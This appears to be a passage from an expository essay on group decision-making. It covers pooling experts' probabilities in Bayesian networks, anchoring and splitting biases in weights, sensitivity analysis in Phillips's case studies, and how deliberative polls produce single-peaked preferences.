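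| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Smith and colleagues argue that a supraBayesian who saw the whole table would put the chance at about 0.05, even if she started out treating the two rates as independent. But that doesn't follow from the structure the group had agreed. The group had also agreed that, once the rates are known, contamination tells us nothing about failure. On that assumption, the likelihood of the full table is proportional to

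θ₁⁵⁰ (1 − θ₁)⁵⁰ × θ₂⁵⁰ (1 − θ₂)⁵⁰

This contains only the totals, not the four numbers inside the table, so a supraBayesian who kept to the agreement would also arrive at about 0.25. To get 0.05, she has to count the joint cases directly, which means giving up the agreed independence. She would have good reason to do so, because independence predicts about 25 items in each cell.

As the theorems guarantee, the panels' separate answers matched the answer of someone who had all the data and believed the agreed structure, but that structure was wrong. Neither panel could have discovered the error from its own total, because totals of 50 and 50 are consistent with any number of joint cases from 0 to 50.

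The group can correct the mistake without giving up separate panels. It adds an arrow from contamination to failure and asks the quality panel for the failure rate among contaminated items. That rate is 5 out of 50, or 0.1, so the probability that an item is contaminated and fails is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The likelihood of the full table again separates into one factor for the contamination rate and another for the failure rates in the two rows. But the quality panel now has to see which items were contaminated, so somebody must have suspected that the arrow was needed. This is another reason to keep disputed arrows in the network at first.

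Someone with access to all the data could also check the agreed independences directly, as the supraBayesian would. Smith and colleagues propose comparing the system's predictions about a policy with what happens after it starts. They think this may work for food policy but would be very difficult during a nuclear emergency.

### Why averaging undoes an agreed independence

The theorems assume that each panel delivers one set of numbers, but the experts on a panel may disagree, and averaging their probabilities can make events dependent even when every expert considers them independent. For instance, if two experts treat events X and Y as independent, but one gives each event a probability of 0.2 and the other gives each 0.8, the averaged probability that both occur is 0.34, while independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

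The average matches the beliefs of someone who thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. If X happens, the expert who gave it 0.8 looks more credible, so Y looks more likely too. The probability of Y rises from 0.5 to 0.34 ÷ 0.5 = 0.68, even though both experts judged X and Y to be independent.

Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, show that a geometric average always preserves independence when there are only two events, and also preserves a network in which one cause has two separate effects. But it can fail to preserve the structure when two independent causes share an effect.

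For example, suppose two experts agree that contamination and control failure are independent and each have a probability of 0.5, so both give the combination a probability of 0.25. They also agree on the probability of illness in every case except when food is contaminated and controls fail, where one says 0.1 and the other 0.9. Because of this disagreement, a geometric average over complete outcomes multiplies the weight of the combination by √(0.1 × 0.9) + √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, which reduces it to 0.15. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the combination a probability of 0.15 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.17, even though both experts had agreed on 0.25.

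Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, propose that the group agree on the graph first and then combine the experts' probabilities separately for each variable, given the variables with arrows into it. In the example, the group would combine the probabilities of contamination, then those of control failure, then those of illness in each of the four cases. The probabilities of contamination and failure stay at 0.5 each, and the probability of both stays at 0.25. The disagreement affects only the disputed chance of illness, which becomes 0.5.

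Any method of averaging would preserve the graph if the group applied it in this way. Faria and Smith use geometric averages so that the result won't depend on whether the experts combine their views before or after seeing new data. They build on *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986), which showed that, under certain conditions, the rules with this property are slightly generalised geometric averages.

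The group can also give experts different weights for different variables. Suppose the expert who said 0.2 has three-quarters of the weight on X and a quarter of the weight on Y. The geometric averages are then 1/3 for X and 2/3 for Y, and the probability of both is their product, 2/9, so X and Y are still independent. A single weight for each expert couldn't reflect that one knows more about X and the other more about Y.

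Faria and Smith avoid impossibility results like Pennock and Wellman's by limiting their method to a graph the group has already agreed on and to data that don't disturb its independences. They also require that if two variables have arrows into the same third variable, an arrow also joins those two. A group whose graph lacks that arrow has to add it, and the graph then no longer records the independence between the two variables.

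The result also depends on which way the arrows point. Suppose both experts give X a probability of 0.5. One gives Y a probability of 0.8 if X happens and 0.2 if it doesn't, and the other gives it 0.8 either way. With an arrow from X to Y, the combined probability of both events is 0.40. With an arrow from Y to X, it is 0.44, although neither expert's beliefs have changed. Pennock and Wellman show that this is a general limitation of combining probabilities one table at a time. Faria and Smith's group therefore has to agree on a causal order before combining any probabilities.

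### Scoring the school meals options

Leonelli and colleagues take the Warwickshire case all the way from an agreed structure to a score. Different panels cover the four attributes, with doctors and public health experts responsible for health, for example, and teachers and school representatives for attainment. The panels agree that each attribute is a straight-line function of the attributes with arrows into it, plus a random error:

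- health = a₁ + error
- attainment = a₂ + b₁₂ × health + error
- cohesion = a₃ + b₁₃ × health + b₂₃ × attainment + error
- cost = a₄ + b₁₄ × health + error

The health panel supplies its beliefs about a₁, and the education panel supplies its beliefs about a₂ and b₁₂. If their uncertainties about a₁ and b₁₂ are uncorrelated, expected attainment is the mean of a₂ plus the mean of b₁₂ times the mean of a₁. Using the illustrative inputs, this gives:

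| Option | Mean of a₁ (expected health) | Mean of a₂ | Mean of b₁₂ | Expected attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise eligibility | 1.5 | 5 | 7 | 15.5 |
| Leave it unchanged | −0.5 | 3 | 7 | −0.5 |
| Lower it | −2 | −6 | 2 | −10 |

The utility of each attribute also includes its square, so the system needs the expected squares. For attainment, writing v₁ and v₂ for the variances of the errors in health and attainment, this is the mean of

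a₂² + 2a₂b₁₂a₁ + b₁₂²a₁² + b₁₂²v₁ + v₂

Each term is a product of quantities that one panel or the other can supply. The weighted sum has 36 terms, with 3 for health, 7 for attainment, 19 for cohesion and 7 for cost. Cohesion has the most because health affects it both directly and through attainment.

The system is adequate only if the mean of each product equals the product of the panels' separate means. This is weaker than requiring full independence between the panels, but it guarantees only that the system can calculate a score from the current inputs. Smith and colleagues' theorems also cover what happens when the panels learn something new.

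With a weight of 0.25 on each attribute, this produces the scores of 1.87, 0.62 and 0.51 given earlier. Leonelli and colleagues then repeat the calculation with a utility function that lets the attributes interact. The number of terms rises from 36 to 3,869, and the highest power of a₁ rises from 2 to 8, because all four attributes depend on health and the utility function can multiply their squares together. Algebra software produces the formula instantly. The options now score 0.97, 0.37 and 0.16, so their ranking is unchanged.

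The panels would find the extra inputs harder to supply, because few experts could estimate the expected eighth power of a health measure. Leonelli and colleagues calculate the higher powers from the means and variances with formulas for normal distributions, so the group also has to accept an assumption of normality. A council that agrees on a weighted sum does not need the higher powers, although the Warwickshire participants had doubts about that form.

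The scores are hard to interpret. Leonelli and colleagues say they scaled the utilities to run from 0 to 1. With four weights of 0.25, no option could score more than 1, yet the weighted sum for raising eligibility is 1.87. Some outcomes may have fallen outside the range they used for scaling.

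## Should the numbers always wait?

Some faults in a model only appear when somebody calculates with it, as when the school meals option scored more than its supposed maximum. A few rough figures early could help a group find such faults sooner, but they could also mislead members who haven't yet agreed on what the figures measure.

### What a group gains by waiting

Barons and colleagues warn against assigning values too early and also consider it unnecessary. To work out what depends on what, group members need to know which attributes they care about, but not how much. Barons and colleagues add that the work often goes most efficiently once the group has at least a provisional map of the problem.

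Suppose the council asks its education panel how likely each of five levels of exam results is under one option. The panel supplies four probabilities, and the fifth follows from them. The council then decides that exam results depend on health, so it needs 20 probabilities, as in the earlier network. Many different sets of 20 average out to the original four, so the council can't work out the 20 from them and can use them only as a check.

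The other argument for waiting is psychological. People who have seen a figure tend to keep their own estimates close to it, an effect called *anchoring*. A councillor who has told colleagues that health deserves 60 per cent of the weight may also find it harder to back down than one who has said only that health matters.

There is good evidence of anchoring in individuals. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, asked 320 people about renting a flat. Participants had to name a rent such that a drop from €1,500 to that rent was worth as much to them as a further drop to €700. Before answering, some considered €860 and €1,020 as possible answers, while others considered €1,340 and €1,180. The first group's answers averaged 42 per cent of the way up the range and the second group's 49 per cent, a difference of about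 €56. People who saw no starting figure, or one low and one high, gave answers in between.

The choice of question can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026), 336 people compared attributes of a flat. The weights depended on whether the questions compared the other attributes with the most important one or the least important one. Using both kinds of question reduced the bias.

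Neither experiment involved groups or compared early numbers with late ones, so they provide no direct evidence that early figures make groups less willing to change their positions. Barons and colleagues' point about efficiency doesn't depend on that claim. Waiting wouldn't remove the anchoring that Sun and colleagues found, because an analyst who suggests a starting figure can bias the answers just as easily late in the process. Having members write down their own figures before they see anyone else's would probably help more.

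An older set of interviews offers indirect evidence about how much an analyst should supply. Humphreys and Wisudha report that researchers interviewed 40 people who lived near a hazardous waste incinerator about waste disposal. People given a list of options and criteria, with every option already evaluated, explored only a few issues and said little about them. People asked to think in terms of options and criteria, without being given any, explored the problem in depth. The ready-made evaluations may have discouraged thought, but so may the ready-made options and criteria. People who were asked only vaguely for their views also explored very little, so some structure seems to help.

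### The board that disagreed about its inputs

The British manufacturer whose board turned down a safer product 11 times is a good example of what a group can do with numbers it doesn't agree on. Phillips writes in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* that the existing product had nearly killed a user, and that the managing director feared the government would ban it. The product brought in 70 per cent of the company's revenue. The safer version would survive a ban, but according to Phillips's original account, *Requisite decision modelling* (1982), it might lose customers to competitors using microchips. The company was also working on better technology of its own.

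Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers separately, then drew a decision tree. It began with the choice between the two products, followed by the main uncertainties: when the threat from new technology would become evident, when the company's own technology would be ready, and how well the new product would sell. When the managing director saw the tree, he remembered that an earlier product launch had been troubled, so Phillips added the possibility of a troubled launch for the new product. The finished tree had 20 paths for the new product and 30 for the old one. The director then guided his team to agree on the probabilities.

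The tree gave the new product its narrow lead, £81.6 million to £77.2 million. A clear launch had a probability of 0.6 and would make the new product worth £88.8 million, which implies that a troubled launch would make it worth about £70.8 million:

0.6 × 88.8 + 0.4 × 70.8 = 81.6

The new product therefore came out ahead only if the launch went well. On these figures, it was the better choice as long as the chance of a clear launch was above about 36 per cent.

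The director asked whether he could justify spending up to £11.6 million, the difference between £88.8 million and £77.2 million, to ensure a clear launch. Phillips said yes. If the director spent more than that, he would do better to keep the old product. But the new product was already worth £81.6 million without the extra spending, so a guaranteed clear launch would add only £7.2 million. The director thought he could get close to a guarantee for less than half of the £11.6 million. Spending £5.8 million would leave him better off if it raised the chance of a clear launch above about 92 per cent.

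The diagram alone reminded the director of the earlier trouble, but he needed the numbers to see how much it might be worth spending to avoid a repeat, and this led him to an option that wasn't in the tree.

At the next board meeting, a portable computer recalculated the tree for the three members who disputed some of its figures. In the 1982 account, the directors made more and more pessimistic assumptions until the old product ranked above the new one. Phillips later added that the new product still ranked first when any two of the three members' objections were accepted. Since nobody believed all three, the board approved the new product at that meeting.

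### Sensitivity analysis instead of agreement

Other groups can use sensitivity analysis the same way. They can work out how much an input would have to change before a different option became best, then ask whether anyone believes the input could be wrong by that much.

Phillips describes how staff at the European Medicines Agency used this method in 2009, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic. They were considering whether to approve vaccines at the end of September, before the trials were complete, or a month later. Their model predicted 216,500 deaths and serious illnesses if they approved the vaccines in September and 291,547 if they waited. Waiting could be justified if the probability of a moderate pandemic was above 0.84, but nobody at the first meeting thought it was that high. They could therefore favour September without agreeing on an exact probability.

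The method protects a group from its disagreements, but not from errors that everyone shares. The pandemic turned out milder than the one in 1918. One mild pandemic doesn't show that the staff's probabilities were wrong, but it illustrates why "nobody believes that" is weaker evidence against a possibility than it seems.

The manufacturer's board had a similar weakness. All three objections could have been right even if no member believed all of them. If each had an even chance of being right and they were unrelated, the chance that all three were right was one in eight. If they all came from the same worry, such as competition from microchips, that chance could have been as high as one in two.

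Sensitivity analysis also can't settle a dispute when the result depends on a number that members disagree about. The three councillors gave health 50, 70 and 80 per cent of the weight, and each favoured a different option, so they would still have to negotiate.

A group can use this method without rushing its structure. Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management spent much of 2005 turning a public survey into 26 criteria. When its experts couldn't agree on a score, the analysts used the median and recorded the highest and lowest scores for later tests. Deep disposal stayed ahead even with pessimistic scores for it and optimistic ones for burial. Phillips says this was the first time all nine members had agreed. One of them, a former chair of Greenpeace UK, had said he would never allow deep disposal. He told Phillips that he changed his mind because all the other options were worse.

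### Splitting an attribute can change its weight

Postponing numbers until a group has agreed on a structure carries some risk, because the way the group divides up its attributes can change the weights it later gives them.

Suppose the council has three attributes (health, attainment and cost) and weights them equally, so health gets one-third of the weight. The council then splits health into physical and mental health and weights the four attributes equally, so health now gets one-half. The scores below are invented, and each option has the same score for both kinds of health.

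| Option | Health | Attainment | Cost | Total with health as one attribute | Total with health split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise eligibility | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 | 75 |
| Leave it unchanged | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 68 |
| Lower it | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 25 |

The split changes the top-ranked option from leaving eligibility unchanged to raising it, although nobody has argued that health matters more. A councillor who wanted that result could get it by asking for more detail on health, and colleagues might accept the request as a technical improvement.

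Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people the same three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives received significantly more weight when they were divided in more detail, an effect known as the *splitting bias*. This happened under several weighting methods, though methods that inferred weights from judgements of whole options were somewhat less affected.

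People probably don't all choose exactly equal weights. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) suggest that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Suppose a councillor would give health 40 per cent of the weight after full reflection, but moves only halfway from equal weights towards that figure. With three attributes, she gives health 0.5 × 0.333 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.37. After the split, equal weights would give health a total of 0.5, so she gives it 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45.

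An analyst who had both answers could work backwards to the councillor's considered weight. The starting points differ by 0.167 and the answers by 0.083, so she must have moved halfway from each starting point towards that weight, which puts it at 0.4. Jacobi and Hobbs applied a model based on this idea to employees of an electricity company, who had each given two sets of weights. The accuracy of the correction depends on the assumption about how people adjust.

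Warning participants about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, cite this as one of two studies that found the bias even after participants had been told to avoid it. They add that some students treated the task as an exercise in minimising the bias rather than reporting what they valued.

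The evidence needs careful reading because averages can create the appearance of a bias. If three people each give 80 per cent of the weight to a different attribute and 10 per cent to each of the other two, the average weights are equal, even though nobody chose weights close to equal. For this reason, *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) warns against drawing conclusions about individuals from averages across large groups.

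The extra weight may also be deserved. Weber and colleagues think that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind. People overlook many of their own objectives, so a councillor who gives health more weight after seeing "mental health" on the list may be correcting an omission. Nobody can observe her true weight, so a change after splitting shows that at least one of her answers is unreliable, but not which one.

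### Weighting the headings first

A group can avoid the first kind of split by weighting broad headings and then dividing each heading's weight among its parts. The council would give health, attainment and cost one-third each, whether or not it had split health. But this can create the opposite problem.

Marttunen and colleagues imagine one heading with two parts and another with five, where all seven parts matter equally. Each part should get one-seventh of the weight, so the second heading needs two and a half times as much as the first. If a group gives the headings equal weight, each part of the first gets 25 per cent and each part of the second only 10 per cent.

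To see whether this happens outside the laboratory, they examined 61 environmental and energy projects, most of which had weighted the headings separately. They could compare headings with many parts and headings with few in 103 sets of weights. In 71 per cent of these, the parts of the smallest heading had a higher average weight than those of the largest. They call this the *asymmetry bias*. It may not always be a mistake, since an analyst might divide a heading into many parts because each one is minor.

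The same projects did not support the idea that people weight all the main headings equally. The lowest weight on a main heading averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. This doesn't rule out Jacobi and Hobbs's explanation, since people could start from equal weights and still end up far from them.

### The same problem with probabilities

Probabilities can also depend on how an analyst divides up the possibilities, which is known as *partition dependence*. Marttunen and colleagues cite experiments, including Fox and Clemen's (2005), in which people anchored on equal probabilities. Sun and colleagues describe later research on surveys, by Prava and colleagues (2016), that also traced partition dependence to people adjusting too little from their starting point.

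Suppose an expert would give a jump in food prices a probability of 0.2 after full reflection, but she starts with equal probabilities for all the listed possibilities and adjusts only halfway towards that judgment. If the possibilities are that prices jump, creep up or hold steady, she gives a jump 0.27. If the group splits jumps into those caused by bad harvests and those caused by energy costs, she gives the two kinds of jump a total of 0.35.

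A food reserve that costs £1 million and saves £3.5 million if prices jump has an expected saving of £0.93 million on the first estimate and £1.23 million on the second. The group would reject the reserve on the first estimate and buy it on the second. Asking only whether prices will jump wouldn't solve the problem, because an expert who starts from equal probabilities for "yes" and "no" would again arrive at 0.35.

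If people anchor like this, no way of dividing the possibilities is neutral, so a facilitator could question the same expert using two different divisions and compare the answers. Expertise may also help. Marttunen and colleagues report that people with more expertise were less inclined to divide resources equally, though that finding concerned money, not probabilities.

### Trial numbers

Barons et al. and Phillips both accept a compromise in which the group draws a provisional structure, works with it and revises it. They differ mainly in what prompts the revisions. Barons et al. rely on what members learn by discussing the subject. Phillips, in *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), relies on members' unease about the model's current results, and the model needs numbers to produce those results.

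In practice, the two approaches overlap. Barons and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis for lasting disputes about arrows. That analysis needs at least rough figures, so a group following their approach can't always settle the structure before estimating any numbers.

Trial numbers can also be useful when nobody believes them. Phillips worked with a drug company that was judging 12 projects on profit, unmet medical need and future potential. The best combination of projects surprised the managers, so they tried giving all the weight to one criterion at a time. Using only profit left out too many drugs that patients needed, using only medical need missed too many chances to make money, and using only future potential might have endangered the current share price. After seeing what each criterion contributed, the managers kept all three.

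However, revising a model because its results feel wrong can bias it towards the option the group already prefers. Suppose a group's first draft is equally likely to favour either of two options, and the members redraw it once if it favours the one they dislike. If the second draft is also equally likely to favour either option, the final model will favour their preferred option three times in four. A facilitator can reduce this bias by asking the group to look for faults just as hard when it likes the result, and by recording the reason for each change.

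### What still has to come first

A group needs to define an event before estimating its probability, and fix an attribute's range before weighting it, because otherwise the numbers mean little. But each number has to wait only for its own part of the structure. The council could try out rough weights for health and cost while it was still arguing about whether social cohesion belonged in the model.

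The figures most worth postponing are those that take a lot of work to collect or are awkward to withdraw. Experts may need weeks to fill in the probabilities for a large network, so it makes sense for the analyst to test it with their own guesses first. Councillors can write down trial weights privately instead of announcing them to people they will later negotiate with.

Before asking for final weights, the council could also have members weight two versions of the attributes, one with health split and one without. If the same option wins both times, the council doesn't need to settle how much detail to include. If different options win, the members have to discuss why their weights changed. They would not have discovered this difference if the council had agreed on only one version.

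## What can be done when the group does not agree on structure?

Comparing two versions of a model helps only if the members are trying to build one together. Members may want such different things that they won't act as a group. Or they may share an aim but see different problems, so each would draw a different network. A group may also seem to agree on a structure only because the people who object stayed silent or weren't invited. More discussion may bring out these hidden objections, but it does little to produce agreement between opponents who each want their own side to win.

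### Members who won't act as one

When a public body works like a court, with members arguing for and against a policy, one side can use a model to support its own case. Suppose a charity says free meals have a 0.8 chance of reducing malnutrition, and a taxpayers' group says 0.2. A model that used 0.5 would represent neither case, and both sides would reject it. But the charity could model its own case and find out how far the 0.8 could fall before its conclusion no longer held. Barons and colleagues note that people have used similar methods for this purpose in real courts. However, neither side has a reason to include evidence that hurts its own case, so the decision-maker has to rely on each side to find the evidence against the other.

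Businesses have this problem less often. In *Decision Analysis and Political Processes*, French and Argyris (2017) argue that decision conferences usually work inside organisations, except in boardroom battles, because colleagues already share most of their aims. Members of any group may also be trading support across decisions, helping friends or protecting their careers. A better attribute won't satisfy someone who rejects the current one for any of these reasons.

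French and Argyris also object to settling such conflicts by combining members' utilities, which assumes that members can agree on a common scale and that they report their preferences honestly. Dishonesty could change the result for the three councillors who gave health 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 of the weight. Their average is 0.67, which favours leaving eligibility unchanged. If the first councillor, who wants to lower it, claims a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the average falls to 0.53 and lowering wins. If the third then claims 1.0, the average rises to 0.6 and eligibility again stays unchanged, but the average no longer reflects the councillors' real preferences.

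French and Argyris conclude that a divided society has to decide through a political process, with separate analyses for different groups as part of the input. Their advice for running a meeting is much the same as that of people who believe in group utilities, but they treat the model as a starting point for discussion and don't regard its numbers as the group's own.

### Members who see different problems

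Suppose every councillor wants fewer hungry children. One thinks low wages cause hunger, another thinks families lack the time and equipment to cook, and a third thinks families are too ashamed to claim help. Each would want different options and different arrows in the model.

The council could build a larger model that contains all three explanations. Members can then test their theories against each other, and may find that several causes work together. Everyone can also find their own concern in the model, as in the combined value tree for West German energy policy. However, such models grow quickly. If malnutrition and each of its causes have five levels, a model with one cause requires 20 probabilities and a model with three requires 4 × 5³ = 500. The group still needs one set of weights to produce one ranking. French and Argyris expect a single analysis that covers everyone's concerns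 to be rare in public decisions.

Alternatively, each group can build its own model and compare the recommendations. Here are invented scores from two such models.

| Option | Charity's model | Finance department's model |
|---|---|---|
| Raise eligibility everywhere | 80 | 5 |
| Try it in ten schools for a year | 70 | 65 |
| Leave it unchanged | 10 | 75 |

Adding the scores would be meaningless because the models use different scales and possibly different attributes. But each side can see, without accepting the other's account of hunger, that the trial is almost as good as its own favourite. If the trial had scored 30 in both, the models would have clarified the conflict without resolving it.

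Parallel models can also help when a group shares its values but can't agree on probabilities. *Axiomatizing the Bayesian Paradigm in Parallel Small Worlds* describes disagreements so wide that almost any strategy could be best under somebody's beliefs. In such cases, analysts fix the disputed quantities at different values in different scenarios and carry out a full decision analysis within each. The council might have one scenario in which wages rise and another in which they stagnate. If the same option does well in both, the members needn't agree on which scenario is likelier. Otherwise, they have no overall score for comparing the options. People can also dispute which scenarios to include, as Barons (2025) points out in *Risk, uncertainty, decision and stakeholders*.

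Peter Checkland, the British systems scientist who developed soft systems methodology, suggested a more modest aim that he called *accommodation*. People who see a situation differently keep their views but look for an action they can all live with. This is often the most realistic aim, because people may be willing to compromise on an action even when they would never give up the beliefs behind their position.

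Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, describe agreements of this kind, though they don't use Checkland's term. Feminists who support abortion rights might join opponents of abortion in backing a ban on a particular practice that the feminists consider unsafe. They may be more willing if they can say publicly that they don't share their allies' reasons. In many countries, feminists and liberals with quite different ideas of equality have supported gender quotas.

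The risk is spurious unanimity, as in Mongin's example of the bridge, where half the supporters were bound to be disappointed. A facilitator can check for this by asking whether everyone's reasons could be right at the same time. They could in the case of the unsafe practice, but they might not be in the school meals trial, because the charity may expect it to succeed while the finance department expects it to fail. The trial can still settle that dispute, but only if both sides agree beforehand on what would count as success. Otherwise, each may claim that the results prove it right. So even an accommodation can require agreement on at least one attribute.

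### When silence looks like agreement

A chair may announce that everyone agrees and move on before anyone can object. *Improving facilitated modelling* (De Gooyert, 2023) distinguishes this kind of visible consensus from actual agreement between people's beliefs. People may think they agree when they don't (*false consensus*), or think they disagree when most of them agree (*pluralistic ignorance*).

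Using a model doesn't necessarily bring disagreements into the open. In a comment on de Gooyert's article, Alberto Franco reported that many of the groups he studied that used models without a facilitator never raised their conflicting views. He thinks this makes the facilitator's role critical, since moderate disagreement about ideas can help a group as long as it doesn't become personal.

A facilitator who expects a well-run process to produce consensus could easily mistake silence for agreement. Veltman, in *Messy methods*, contrasts a leading account of group model building, which says that such a process leads to consensus "almost automatically", with group causal mapping, which emphasises negotiation. Asking people whether they agree may not be enough either. De Gooyert, Rouwette and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive change and consensus forming in facilitated modelling*, call it a problem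 that the evidence for facilitated modelling workshops relies mainly on participants' own assessments.

De Gooyert raises two possible remedies as questions for research. One is to interview people about sensitive issues before the workshop, so that the facilitator can make sure the group discusses them. The other is to avoid combining the analysis with team building, which tends to discourage uncomfortable discussions.

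Anonymous rounds, like those in BARD, address the fear of being the only one to object. Suppose five of eight members think the network leaves out the shame of claiming free meals, but each will say so only after somebody else has. In an open meeting, nobody speaks and everyone seems to agree with the network. If members write down their objections anonymously, all five objections appear at once. But the group then can't tell whether an objection comes from someone with direct experience of the problem. Anonymity also can't help people who aren't taking part.

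### People nobody invited

According to Barons, the group that first structures a problem may be only its owner and a few key advisers. They describe the problem as they currently see it, and the owner usually has a good idea of which experts to trust. They can therefore influence the question, the evidence and who answers it. People who join later may find it hard to change what is being measured, even if they can change the numbers.

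The strongest objection to agreeing on structure first is that it can make this exclusion look like a technical matter. Parents can see and challenge a decision to give shame no weight, but they have no weight to challenge if shame never appears in the model. The council might then reject automatic enrolment because its model shows only the extra cost, even though families would have said that applying for free meals was the hardest part.

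Barons recognises part of the difficulty. She says people have to resolve some uncertainties by deliberation, including whose values should dominate (the decision-maker's, the government's or society's). She also says that good facilitators enable everyone to contribute and should record why participants judged something relevant. Outsiders can question those reasons only if they can see the record.

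Public bodies have also begun to consult more widely, which French and Argyris attribute partly to distrust after disasters such as Chernobyl and the spread of mad cow disease. Many now hold stakeholder workshops, which resemble decision conferences. But participants mostly discuss how to balance conflicting objectives, and they seldom model risk formally. The public may therefore influence the weights on those objectives while officials and experts still decide what causes what.

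Separate meetings for each group can go further. Parents could build their own list of attributes and arrows without having to contradict a head teacher, and the council would receive it before settling on a structure. However, someone still has to decide what to do with the separate lists. An analyst who merges them in private gains the power that the meetings were supposed to share, so the groups need to see and correct the result. Groups that meet separately also miss the chance to hear one another's reasons.

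*Deliberative polls* make invitations fairer by selecting people at random. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, then invite its members to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in randomly assigned small groups and question competing experts. Moderators try to get everyone to take part and keep anyone from dominating. People can still decline, and the organisers control the agenda by choosing the question and the options.

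### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

These polls have also provided evidence on *meta-agreement*, a weaker goal than a shared model. In meta-agreement, people agree on the dimension along which the options differ, but not on which option is best. This can be enough to prevent cycles in majority voting (where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A).

Suppose three new councillors rank the school meals options as follows.

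| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Raise | Leave unchanged | Lower |
| B | Leave unchanged | Lower | Raise |
| C | Lower | Raise | Leave unchanged |

Raising beats leaving eligibility unchanged by two votes to one, leaving it unchanged beats lowering it, and lowering it beats raising it. Whatever the council chooses, a majority would prefer another option. The chair can get any result by choosing the order of the votes. For example, if the council first compares raising eligibility with leaving it unchanged, raising wins and then loses to lowering.

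The options can be ordered by how many pupils would qualify, from lowering eligibility to leaving it unchanged to raising it. A and B each like options less the further they are from their favourite, but C prefers both extremes to the middle. Suppose C starts to think about the choice in terms of how many pupils should qualify, and still wants to lower eligibility but now prefers leaving it unchanged to raising it. Leaving it unchanged then beats raising it with the votes of B and C, and beats lowering it with the votes of A and B. This removes the cycle without changing anyone's first choice.

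The councillors' preferences are now *single-peaked*, which means the options can be put in one left-to-right order where every councillor has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats any other option in a head-to-head vote. Against an option to its right, it gets the votes of the middle voter and everyone to that voter's left, who together are a majority. The same argument applies to options on its left.

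Using the middle weight also protects the group from exaggeration. The three councillors who disagreed about the weight on health have single-peaked preferences over the same arrangement. The middle weight is 0.7, and it stays at 0.7 if the first councillor claims 0.1 instead of 0.5. The council leaves eligibility unchanged, whereas averaging the weights would have rewarded the false claim.

### What happened in the deliberative polls

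In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) suggest that discussion can produce single-peaked preferences in three steps. People first settle on a common dimension, such as the trade-off between cost and the environment. They then place the options along it, perhaps with coal at the cheap but dirty end, natural gas in the middle, and wind at the clean but expensive end. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the rest by their distance from it.

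To test whether discussion has this effect, they analysed nine deliberative polls, each with 132 to 343 participants, covering 13 issues in total. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same arrangement of options. In the three-councillor cycle, that share is two-thirds.

| How much public attention the issues had received | Issues | Share before | Share after |
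|---|---|---|---|
| Little (electricity policies in Texas; sharing tax revenue around New Haven) | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Some (broader goals for electricity in Texas) | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| A lot (New Haven's airport; Australia's head of state; the British monarchy) | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The share rose by an average of 10 percentage points across all 13 issues. The largest increase was for tax revenue in New Haven, from 52 to 80 per cent. The four options on that issue had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

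The rows start at different levels partly because the issues had different numbers of options. If nobody ranks any options as tied, the share can't fall below 67 per cent with three options, 33 per cent with four or 13 per cent with five. All the issues in the last row had three options. List and colleagues made a rough adjustment for this and still found the largest increases on the issues that people had discussed least.

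Agreement on first choices increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average, so people weren't simply coming to want the same thing. Learning seems to have mattered. On the ten issues with usable knowledge tests, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among those who knew less. But nobody assigned participants to learn more, so the better-informed half may have differed in other ways. A separate experiment in New Haven is better evidence that the discussion itself had an effect. Half the participants discussed tax revenue first and half second, and in each half most or all of the increase came in the period when they discussed it.

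The polls are less convincing as evidence that discussion gets groups out of cycles. On all 13 issues, one option could already beat or tie with every other before the discussion began, so there was no deadlock over the top option to resolve. Discussion did change which option came top on eight issues.

Participants also received a short list of options, whereas a planning group may have to create its own. The council's 60 combinations of eligibility, funding, holiday provision and enrolment have no natural order along a single dimension. Meta-agreement is more promising for choices of degree, such as how many pupils should qualify.

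### Is agreeing on the dimension any easier?

Ottonelli and Porello argue that meta-agreement requires more than it seems. If everyone agreed that fairness was the only issue and agreed on which options were fairer, they would all rank the options in the same order. To disagree along a shared dimension, they need two opposed values, such as fairness and productivity. They must also mean the same things by both words and accept that any option that is fairer than another is also less productive. They must agree on the facts about each option too, although many political arguments are about those facts.

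The energy example shows that this can be fragile. The line from coal to wind represents a trade-off between cost and cleanliness only while cleaner sources cost more. If some participants believe that wind has become cheaper than gas, they no longer see the same trade-off as the others.

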